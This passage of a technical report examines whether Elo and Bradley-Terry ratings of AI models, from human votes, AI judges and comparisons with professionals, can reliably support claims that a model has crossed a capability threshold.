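Ordinary Elo predicted better than multidimensional Elo on five of the eight datasets. On chess and Go, multidimensional Elo did slightly better than ordinary Elo, but TrueSkill, which like ordinary Elo gives each player a single skill rating, did better than both. Methods that use more than one number per player were clearly better only on Hearthstone.

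A wrong rating model can predict better than a richer one because a method's total loss has two parts. One is the error that would remain even with the best possible settings, which richer methods reduce. The other is the error from learning those settings from limited data, which grows with the number of settings. With 129 AI models there are 8,256 pairs, so even 1.5 million comparisons give only about 181 per pair on average, and a pair's own win rate has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. The ratings use thousands of comparisons for each model, so they will usually predict a pair's next result better than its own win rate does, unless the pair's matchup effect is larger than that error. In simulations with few games per player, Elo also did well on results that did not follow its model, but richer methods could overtake it once the data were dense.

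A significance test, by contrast, combines evidence from the whole dataset and can detect departures from the model that are too small or scattered for accounting for them to improve predictions. The test can therefore reject the model even though Elo predicts well.

This is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for a threshold claim, because errors large enough to affect the claim can barely change the average loss. If every prediction for evenly matched models were wrong by 30 points, the loss would rise by only about 0.004, but an error of that size could halve a target's 60-point lead over a threshold.

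Tang and colleagues warn that an Elo fit can put competitors in the wrong order, even with unlimited data, if some pairs meet more often than others, as they have on Arena. If every pair meets equally often, a fit with unlimited data orders competitors by their average win rate, which is the correct order under strong transitivity.

### Related models on Chatbot Arena

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested additivity more directly, using 1.8 million human votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, it compared their head-to-head log-odds with the log-odds implied by their results against those opponents. The two estimates use different votes. If additivity holds, they should agree on average, and a line fitted through them should have a slope of 1.

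For models from different companies, the slope was 0.99, almost exactly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It was 1.10 for different generations from one company, 1.23 for different sizes of one generation and 1.28 for versions of the same model. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive comparisons with the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against opponents they had in common implied 60.3%. The direct comparisons therefore give a lead of 105 rating points, while the results against common opponents give 73.

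Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from the study of human choice. Voters compare two nearly identical answers on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently than it would between two very different answers, where personal taste matters more. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was stronger for models whose answers resembled each other in wording and format. Versions of one model also tied more often than unrelated models did (44% versus 35%).

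In a separate fit of the whole dataset, with ties removed, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times the Bradley-Terry prediction (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). Counting ties as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowered this ratio to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a less conclusive result in the same direction.

Correcting for the effect hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, because most comparisons are between unrelated models. The correction matters more when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor lies at a threshold and the new model beats it by 60 points with ties removed. Dividing by 1.37 reduces that lead to about 44 points on the scale that applies to unrelated opponents. The Language Model Council suspects that a model has an unfair advantage against a smaller version of itself, and the result supports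 this. Reference models from other companies avoid this bias.

### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

Departures from additivity can also come from inconsistent verdicts by an AI judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models at a time and had an AI judge compare each pair of their answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, in both orders. They counted the instructions on which the three verdicts were inconsistent, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

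GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. The rate was highest when all three were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 20.9% to 22.9%. A judge that picked winners by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance. The order in which it saw the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

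Both judges are now old, so their exact rates may not apply to current judges. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), later research has found that such contradictions are common, vary between models and tasks, and are worse for weaker judges.

Most of the contradictions cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the overall win rates among 20 models contained no cycle, but they did depart from additivity. For example, GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%, a difference of about 33 rating points. With 805 instructions per pair, sampling error alone could typically produce a difference of about 22 points if the three results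 were independent, so this example is weak evidence on its own.

Rankings based on a single baseline were nevertheless unstable. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models had the same rank in any two rankings. Closely matched models can swap places after a small change, so these percentages are a poor guide to the size of the errors in points.

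Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results. Doing this with a correction for answer length raised the Kendall correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. Comparing a model with many opponents averages out the effects of particular matchups but doesn't show how large those effects were. Judging each pair in both orders, rather than in one random order, also reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%. Some contradictions remained even where order made no difference.

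*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) proposes filtering the data first. The method rewords each prompt several times, collects verdicts on all the models for each wording and discards the wordings whose verdicts contain too many cycles. This makes sense if the cycles come from the judge's errors, but if they come from real differences between the models, such as one being good at the tasks where another is weak, filtering removes the evidence that a single number is inadequate. A developer who filters should therefore report the rating with and without the discarded comparisons.

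### Opponents in SocialGym

Some evidence suggests that a rating can depend very little on the choice of opponents. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a benchmark of social games such as Werewolves, Coup and Liar's Dice, the rules determine who wins, so a judge's contradictions cannot affect the results. Ten models played each other in 18 competitive games, producing about 3,700 pairwise results per model.

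To check for matchup effects, He and colleagues refitted each model's rating three times, using only its results against the top three models, the middle four or the bottom three. They kept the opponents' ratings fixed. A model's rating changed by only 8 points on average. They also compared 25 win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with the rates the overall ratings predicted, and 21 were within 2 percentage points.

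An average change of 8 rating points is about what sampling error would produce. With 1,200 results against nearly equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 10 points, and more if results from the same game are related. The largest gaps between observed and predicted win rates were about 4 percentage points. For example, Gemma3-4B won 51% against weaker opponents when its rating implied 55%, a difference of 28 rating points based on 514 results.

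This is good evidence that opponents' overall strength made little difference in that tournament, but the ten models' ratings span only 200 points, and a departure from additivity may be too small to notice over so short a range. A frontier model may be several hundred points above the references available to test it. Dividing opponents by strength also can't reveal an advantage over one company's models if each group contains models from several companies.

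The tournament also averages over very different games. Qwen3-1.7B finished last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, a bluffing game. Across the four bluffing games, Gemma3-4B came third and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. The ranking from the two economic games was almost uncorrelated with the overall ranking (0.04). An overall rating can therefore be stable across opponents but still depend heavily on the mix of tasks. A matchup effect in one game can also disappear in the average if another game has the opposite effect.

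### Refitting against separate groups of references

A developer can run a similar check on a target model without fitting a more complicated rating system.

1. Before seeing the results, divide the references into groups that might reveal different matchup effects, for example by strength and by company.
2. Fit the references' ratings to their comparisons with each other and hold those ratings fixed.
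3. Fit the target's rating separately to its comparisons with each group.
4. Compare the spread of these ratings with the spread that sampling error would produce.

Suppose the threshold is 1500 and the target has 400 comparisons with each of four groups of equally strong references. The target's rating estimated from each group then has a standard error of about 17 points. The four ratings are 1610, 1575, 1545 and 1510, and average 1560.

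If a developer combined all 1,600 comparisons and assumed no matchup effects, the 95% margin would be about ±17 points, and the target would easily clear the threshold. But the four ratings have a standard deviation of about 43 points, much more than the 17 expected from sampling error. The sum of their squared distances from the average, divided by the squared standard error, is about 18. If the target were equally strong against every group, this figure would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

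Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves an estimated spread between groups of √(43² − 17²), or about 39 points. If the four groups are treated as a sample of the kinds of opponents the target might meet, the standard error of the target's average rating is 43/√4, or about 21 points. With the multiplier of 3.18 for a sample of four, the 95% margin is about ±68 points, so the interval runs from 1492 to 1628 and includes the threshold.

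The developer should report all four ratings as well as their average. A reader can then see that the target was above the threshold against every group, but by only 10 points against one of them. If the groups differ mainly in strength, a steady rise or fall in the ratings from weak to strong references suggests that additivity is failing. If the rating against one company's models differs sharply from the others, a matchup effect is more likely.

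With only 100 comparisons per group, each rating has a standard error of about 35 points, so a matchup effect of 30 points would be hard to detect. Errors in the references' fixed ratings can also create differences between groups, so the expected spread in the fourth step should account for these errors.

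## Whether winning comparisons shows the capability in question

The fourth premise of a threshold claim is that models with more of the relevant capability win more comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit cannot test this premise because it uses only the verdicts. A model that wins 64% of its comparisons by writing more attractive answers gets the same 100-point lead as one that wins 64% by being more competent.

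### What judges reward besides ability

Judges can favour an answer for its length, layout or position. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI and human judges also often prefer answers that confirm their existing views or sound assertive, even if the answers are wrong. Position still strongly affects some recent AI judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on one collection of long texts, GPT-5.2 chose the same position before and after the answers were swapped in 55.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

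Refusals are a particular problem for thresholds about weapons or hacking. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people rated answers lower when they had more refusal or disclaimer language (2.14 points per standard deviation) and higher when they were longer (5.56 points). A model that declines a dangerous request may therefore lose the comparison even though it could have done what the user asked.

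*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) estimated how much presentation matters in about 127,000 French votes on 116 models. The votes came from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Chatbot Arena. The study added 13 features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, including length, bold text and variety of vocabulary. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning (about 18 Elo points), and one with one standard deviation more length had 8.3% higher odds (about 14 points). Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. GPT-OSS 120B fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

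Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking is the true one. They compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, for the 38 models on both lists. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw votes, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. A longer answer may be more complete, and a better model may organise its answers better, so the adjustment can remove real quality along with the bias. Correlations with narrower tests were often lower. For SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the raw ranking's correlation was 0.413, though only 12 models had scores on both.

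The bias varies greatly between AI judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was. They added impressive-sounding but empty clauses to some. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with the added clauses in 100% of the pairs with equal content. It penalised obvious filler, so it was not simply favouring length.

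Among the fifteen judges, the elaboration raised an answer's rating by about 310 Elo points with Llama 3.1 8B as judge, 170 with GPT-4o-mini and 9 with Claude Opus 4.8. The last figure comes from a single set of 30 answers. Even Opus 4.8 strongly favored whichever answer came first, by about 236 points. A developer can cancel this order effect by showing every pair in both orders.

### Why more comparisons cannot remove the bias

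The obvious remedy is to estimate the judge's preference for elaboration and subtract it. Let x be 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a plain one, and let c be the judge's preference. The chance that answer a beats answer b is then

σ(θa − θb + c(xa − xb))

where θ is the answer's real quality. Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract δ from c. Every predicted probability stays the same, so the verdicts cannot distinguish a biased judge from a judge who is right that the elaborated answers are better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information at all about c.

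Software will still output a value for c if it subtracts a penalty for extreme strengths. The penalty then determines how much of an answer's success counts as bias, much as it determines the gap between two disconnected groups of models. Using the penalty implicitly treats quality and elaboration as unrelated. In a collection of machine-written summaries where the longer ones were better, the correction lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

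The French votes avoid this problem because each model uses more bold text in some answers than in others, and the fit can compare them. The votes still cannot show whether bold text sways voters or merely accompanies better answers. Evaluators can test this by writing the same content in a plain and an elaborated version and having the judge compare the two. The quality then cancels, and the verdicts measure c directly. Alternatively, evaluators can check the judge against abilities measured without it.

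### A test with solved problems

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, makes such a check. Its starting point is a benchmark that strong models have nearly mastered. The researchers asked whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how well it would do on hard ones. They simulated the situation with past models, for which the answer is known:

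1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. Seven or eight models from one half-year served as references, and eight from the next half-year as targets.
2. They called an item saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. They set the remaining, harder items aside.
3. They drew up to 100 saturated items in each subject and kept only the transcripts that ended in a correct answer. A transcript records the model's reasoning, its use of tools and its final answer.
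4. They showed an AI judge two models' transcripts for the same item, in both orders, and asked which came from the more capable model. The judge was itself one of the three strongest references.
5. They turned the verdicts into an estimate of each target's ability and compared it with the target's measured ability on the harder items.

For the last step they used item response theory (IRT), which estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale. In a typical form of IRT, an extra half unit of ability raises a model's chance of solving an item from 50% to 62%.

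This design tests the premise more fairly than a popularity vote does. The judge must answer a question about capability instead of preference, and it cannot rely on spotting wrong answers, because there are none. It also never sees the harder items. With eight references and eight targets, the researchers compared 92 pairs of models per subject, producing up to 18,400 verdicts.

The main results cover 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. Most have open weights, because companies usually hide the reasoning of their closed models.

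### A longer derivation with a slip

In one item from the study, models had to give the possible energies of a simple quantum system, which are +ε and −ε. GPT-OSS 20B, a weak reference, answered correctly in 722 characters and treated the key fact as well known. The target, GLM-5.2, also answered correctly but used 2,141 characters and derived the fact step by step. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, picked GLM-5.2 in both presentation orders and praised its rigour.

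The derivation incorrectly gives the sum of the squares of +1 and −1 as 1, when it is 2. The judge missed this error in both orders.

The judge's verdict was still right, since GLM-5.2's measured ability was 1.71 and GPT-OSS 20B's was 0.01. But the judge chose GLM-5.2 because it had written out a derivation, without checking whether the derivation was sound. That works as long as stronger models tend to show more of their work, but a weak model that had learned to write long derivations could also win such comparisons. When the same judge graded the two transcripts separately on a scale from 1 to 10, it gave both a 6, so it could tell the models apart only by seeing them side by side.

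### From verdicts to an ability estimate

The study's estimator differs from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit because it uses references of known ability to learn what a win is worth. It starts with the log-odds. If a target wins w of n verdicts against one reference on one benchmark, its lead in the judge's eyes is

ℓ = log((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

Adding one to each model's wins keeps ℓ finite when one model wins every time. A target that wins 140 of 200 verdicts has ℓ = log(141/61), or about 0.84, which is 146 Elo points.

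The researchers next estimate the judge's sensitivity, k. The judge has also compared the references with each other, and their abilities are known, so the researchers plot ℓ for each pair of references against the difference in their abilities. They fit a straight line, and its slope is k. They do this separately for each benchmark and discard any benchmark on which k is zero or negative, because the judge does not favour the more able model there.

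Each comparison with a reference r now gives an estimate of the target's ability:

estimate = ability of r + ℓ/k

If k is 0.8 and the reference has an ability of 0.5, the target in the example is 0.84/0.8, or about 1.05 units, above the reference, at 1.55. If k is 0.4, the same 140 wins put the target at about 2.6. An Elo rating alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, because a unit of ability corresponds to 139 Elo points when k is 0.8 but only 69 when k is 0.4.

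The same lead between two models can produce very different win rates, depending on how sensitive the judge is to differences between them. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge a multiplier γ, so that a model with score si beats one with score sj with probability σ(γ(si − sj)). In one pool of eight AI judges, γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. A model that leads by half a unit would win 85% of comparisons under the most sensitive judge and 51% under the least sensitive. The researchers also simulated such mixed pools and fitted the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which treats all judges as equally sensitive. As the data grew, the model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often, because they shrank around biased estimates.

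But γ only measures how sharply a judge responds to the ranking derived from the whole panel's verdicts. If all the judges prefer elaborate answers, the judge with the strongest preference could have the highest γ. The sensitivity k is better evidence of discernment because it is based on abilities estimated from test results.

The final step combines the estimates from all references and benchmarks. Each gets the weight

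ω = k²/τ²

where τ² is the scatter of the reference pairs around the fitted line. A sensitive and consistent judge therefore counts for more. The estimator also includes a prior that the target resembles the references. If the references have mean ability m and standard deviation s, the result is

ability = (sum of ω × estimate + m/s²) / (sum of ω + 1/s²)

Suppose the references average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and τ is 0.6. Every estimate in the following table is 1.55, so only the amount of evidence differs.

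| Evidence | Weight of the comparisons | Weight of the prior | Final ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight references, k = 0.8 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| One reference, k = 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| Eight references, k = 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.88 |

If the threshold were 1.2, the target would cross it only in the first row. Pulling estimates towards the references' mean is reasonable when the aim is a small average error. It is more of a problem for a threshold claim, because new models are usually stronger than old ones, and weak evidence makes a new model look like an ordinary old one. A target with no usable comparisons gets exactly the references' mean. The weights are also calculated as if the eight estimates were independent, but all eight use the same transcripts of the target, so the comparisons count for somewhat more than they should.

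### How accurate the estimates were

The researchers report the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between estimated and measured ability. They compare the judge with a baseline that gives every target the references' mean ability, reasoning that a saturated score contains no further information.

| Subject | Baseline | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
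| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Average | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The judge reduced the error by a factor of about five overall, but when the researchers accounted for the estimates' stability, the improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Transcripts in these subjects are long and involve many decisions about which tools to use, so two models can reach the same solution by visibly different routes. In maths and science the method was unreliable over time. The judge was no better than the baseline in four of the ten combinations of subject and half-year that the researchers tested, going back to early 2024.

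None of three simpler methods came close. Having the judge grade single transcripts gave an average error of 1.01, as did using a statistical summary of the text. Using simple features such as length, number of tool calls and frequency of hedging gave an error of 0.86. This last result is evidence that the judge did not merely reward length, at least for these models.

The references' mean is an easy baseline to beat, however, because it ignores progress. Anyone who expected the new models to be better than the old ones would have beaten it. The paper's list of model abilities allows a harder comparison, with a forecaster who knew the average ability of the eight early-2026 models in each domain but not how they differed, and so gave all eight the average. In coding, the forecaster's mean squared error would have been about 0.11, and the judge's was also 0.11. In science, the forecaster's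 would have been about 0.03, and the judge's was 0.25.

The late-2025 coding models differed much more from each other, and there the judge did far better (0.17 against about 0.62). The comparison is rough because the list uses abilities measured on all items, not just the harder ones. Still, the result suggests that the judge can recognise a new generation of models and separate strong models from weak ones when they are far apart, but adds little when they are close.

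The estimates also depended on seeing the models' reasoning. Hiding it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Outside evaluators of a closed model usually can't see its reasoning. When the researchers tested six closed models in coding under this condition, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge still beat the baseline on all six.

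The reliability of a threshold claim also depends on which subject the comparisons come from. Verdicts on coding transcripts predicted cybersecurity ability well, with an error of 0.33, and verdicts on cybersecurity transcripts predicted coding ability with an error of 0.35. Verdicts on academic questions predicted coding ability poorly. Maths transcripts gave an error of 2.52, worse than the baseline's 2.14, and science transcripts gave 1.59. A developer therefore cannot infer hacking ability from a model's wins on maths or science questions. The study did not test the skills needed for biological or chemical weapons.

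### Models stronger than every reference

A frontier model is often stronger than all the references available to judge it. The researchers found no sign in any of the four subjects that the error grew with a target's lead over the strongest reference. The three methods that use fewer resources all got worse as the lead increased.

This is encouraging, but these targets were only half a year newer than their references. When the researchers tested the same early-2026 science targets with older references, the error rose from 0.25 with references from late 2025 to 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. Old targets were equally hard to place with much newer references. The difficulty therefore seems to come from how different the models are, and a target can differ from its references in ways other than being stronger.

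The clearest example comes from early 2025, when open models that reason at length before answering entered the study. The reference models and the judge all dated from late 2024 and did not reason at length. In maths, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three target models that did not reason at length and 6.20 for the five that did. The judge's verdicts placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low.

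Giving each of the five the references' mean would have been more accurate, which means the method placed at least some of them below the average of the models they had overtaken. A long reasoning transcript contains many false starts and corrections, which an older judge may have taken for signs of weakness. But this can explain only part of the error, because when the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the error fell to 3.37, still far above the error for the other three. With only five models, the drop could also be chance.

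Averaging three judges reduced the error across all eight maths targets from 3.97 to 2.75, compared with 3.41 for the baseline. The three judges came from the same generation, and none had a model of the new kind among its references.

The failure is serious for safety because the judge underestimates capability at a time when a model may have suddenly crossed a threshold. A new training method is one of the most likely causes of such a jump, and it also makes the appearance of a transcript a poor guide to the model's ability. A developer who relied on the judge in early 2025 would have concluded that the new models were unremarkable.

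### Better references and more items

The choice of references strongly affected the estimates. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports that removing the stronger references increased the error much more than removing the weaker ones. This agrees with the rule that comparisons are most informative between models of similar strength, since most of the targets were closer to the strong references. Removing the strong references may also have increased the error because the line that determines k then covers only the lower part of the scale and the prior's mean falls.

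Adding items reduced the error less reliably. The error fell in some cases and barely changed in others, and in maths in early 2026 it rose as items were added and did not come down again. The likely cause is a systematic bias that each new item reinforces, since random mistakes by the judge would average out. The prior and the noise partly hide such a bias when there are few items, but with many items the estimate settles on the wrong value.

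The main results may also slightly overstate how well the method works. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest references solved it, so weaker models still failed some of these items. The researchers repeated the analysis with stricter definitions, the strictest of which required all references and targets to solve the item. The table gives the judge's error as a share of the baseline's error.

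| Subject | Three strongest references solve the item | All references and targets solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Maths | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| All subjects | 0.19 | 0.49 |

In science the judge's advantage disappeared, partly because the easiest items leave a strong model little room to distinguish itself. The stricter rule also moves items into the harder set, which changes the abilities the judge has to predict. The advantage held up best in coding, but the number of coding items fell from 159 to 52.

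### How fine a threshold the method can resolve

The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical error in units of ability, which is about 0.5 for the average of 0.26. The following table compares the typical error in each subject with the distance between neighbouring models in late 2025, calculated from the paper's list of abilities.

| Subject | Typical error | Average gap between neighbouring models |
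|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Coding | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The error is larger than the gap between neighbouring models in every subject, and more than three times as large in cybersecurity. The gaps were even smaller among the models of early 2026, averaging 0.15 in coding and 0.08 in science. This method is therefore too imprecise to place a threshold between two neighbouring models. The measured abilities are themselves uncertain, with 95% margins of about ±0.4 units in cybersecurity and ±0.15 in science, but this explains only a small part of the error.

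If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a typical error of 0.5 means a 95% margin of about one unit each way. A developer who wants one-sided 95% confidence that a model has crossed a threshold would need an estimate about 0.8 units above it (0.6 in coding and 1.1 in maths). To argue that the model is safely below the threshold, the developer would need an estimate the same distance below it.

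Between late 2025 and early 2026, the average coding ability of the models in the study rose by about one unit, so the judge's estimate usually shows which of the two half-years a model's coding ability is closer to. Average science ability rose by only about 0.45 units, the size of a typical error, so a single estimate often can't show this for science.

The margins apply only if the next models differ from their references about as much as the models of late 2025 and early 2026 did. For the five reasoning models of early 2025, the typical error in maths was 2.5 units, and an interval of one unit each way would not have contained the measured ability of any of them.

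## Where a threshold lies on a rating scale

A rating compares a model with other models, but a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network by itself. The fifth premise of a threshold claim is that somebody knows which rating corresponds to that ability. Without this knowledge, a developer can't rule out that a model beats every reference model 90% of the time while it and all the reference models fail the task the threshold names. This possibility is easy to overlook because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* notes, people interpret a result such as winning 62% of matches as describing a hidden property of the model.

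### One winning record, three levels of ability

Suppose a task consists of a long series of steps, and each model has a fixed chance of getting any step right. Two models attempt the task separately, and the one that gets further before its first mistake wins. Let the target's chance per step be a and the reference's chance be b. The target wins if it gets a step right on which the reference fails, which has probability a(1 − b) at each step that both reach. The reverse has probability b(1 − a). If we leave out ties, the target's odds of winning are therefore

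a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with log(a/(1 − a)) as the target's strength. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete ten steps in a row.

| Reference's chance per step | Target's chance per step | Target's wins, without ties | Reference completes ten steps | Target completes ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% | almost never | 0.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 35% |
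| 90% | 98.8% | 90% | 35% | 88% |

The target leads by 382 Elo points in every row, but it almost always fails the task in the first row and usually succeeds in the last. A developer can find out which row applies by testing the reference alone, but not by collecting more wins and losses. If the reference completes ten steps about a third of the time, the last row applies, and the developer can convert every rating in the pool into a chance of completing the task.

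That conversion works only because the example has a simple rule linking strength to success. For real tasks, evaluators have to find the link by experiment. They can compare models with people, opponents that already have human ratings, models whose risks someone has assessed, or tasks of known difficulty.

### Professionals as opponents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared AI models directly with experienced professionals. The researchers collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task took an expert seven hours on average. The published results come from a subset of 220 tasks.

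For each task, other experts from the same occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

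Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models in these October 2025 results, and its work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is a poor guide to the current frontier, but it shows how hard it is to interpret a human reference point.

When ties are counted together with wins, parity lies above 50%. Two equally good competitors who tie in 10% of their comparisons each win or tie 55% of the time. Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. If a tenth of its comparisons were ties, it won 37.6% and lost 52.4%. Counting each tie as half a win would then put it about 52 Elo points below the professionals, compared with 17 points if 47.6% is treated as an ordinary win rate.

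Even true parity means only that graders prefer the model's work as often as the professional's. A model could reach it by doing excellent work on half the tasks and useless work on the other half. Graders can also rank two pieces of work without deciding whether either is good enough to use. If a threshold concerns replacing a specialist, how often the model's work fails outright may matter more than how often graders prefer it.

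Presentation also affected the results. Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points with a prompt telling it to check its files for errors and correct the layout. Near 50%, that increase equals about 35 Elo points, so a developer could move a model across a human reference line without retraining it.

The margin of error depends on how strongly the results of the nine comparisons on each task are correlated. If they were all independent, a result near 50% would have a 95% margin of about ±2 percentage points. If all nine always agreed, the effective sample size would be the 220 tasks, and the margin would be nearly ±7 points. Opus 4.1's distance from 50% lies between these two margins.

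Grading one comparison took over an hour on average, so rating a single model this way takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. They recommend human graders and do not consider the AI grader a full substitute.

### Which people, and under what conditions

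"Better than a human" is also ambiguous because humans differ. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then rated it again after an AI system or a person tried to persuade them in a text conversation. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

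The first group of human persuaders was a representative sample of 132 online workers. The second was 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

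| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points | AI's effect as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Coached elite debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If a policy required stronger safeguards for any model at least 1.5 times as persuasive as a human, the AI systems would meet that threshold when compared with the first three groups but not with the coached debaters. Whether the same systems meet a threshold can therefore depend on which people they are compared with, just as it can depend on the choice of reference models.

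The conditions of the contest had as large an effect. In the first study, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it had no lead over the coached debaters, which shows that its advantage came from the amount of text and not from better sentences. The unrestricted condition is also a valid test, because it is closer to what a real influence campaign could use.

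The human reference point is still informative here because the highest of the study's 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, four points below the unrestricted AI. Earlier experiments cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found that AI models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants.

Another advantage of persuasion over most subjects is that its outcome has its own unit. A regulator could set the threshold at a 10-point change in attitude, without any comparison to humans. The researchers also measured real donations to the charity Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. A win rate between two models doesn't show the size of either model's effect, since both might raise nothing or both might raise a large sum.

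Comparing models with human opponents suits thresholds about replacing experts, such as Anthropic's higher threshold for novel weapons. A threshold about helping beginners needs a different experiment, in which beginners attempt the task with and without the model. A model might write a better plan than a specialist would, but a beginner might still be unable to carry it out.

### Opponents that already have human ratings

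Comparing models with people is easier in chess and competitive programming, because thousands of players already have ratings. An evaluator can place a model on the same scale by having it play a chess program whose strength relative to human players is known, or by giving it the problems from a past contest on Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for ratings.

A programming contest ends in a ranking of all contestants and not in separate games. An evaluator can nevertheless treat the ranking as a set of comparisons. If a contestant has rating R and the others have ratings Rj, the expected place is

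1 + sum over the others of 1 / (1 + 10^((R − Rj)/400))

because each term is the chance that one of the others finishes ahead. The evaluator then looks for the R at which the expected place equals the place the model would have taken.

Suppose 1,000 people took part, with 600 rated 1200, 300 rated 1600 and 100 rated 2000. A model that would have finished 150th gets a rating of about 1835. This rating is easier to interpret than one from a pool of AI models, because anyone who knows the site can look up what people with the same rating have achieved.

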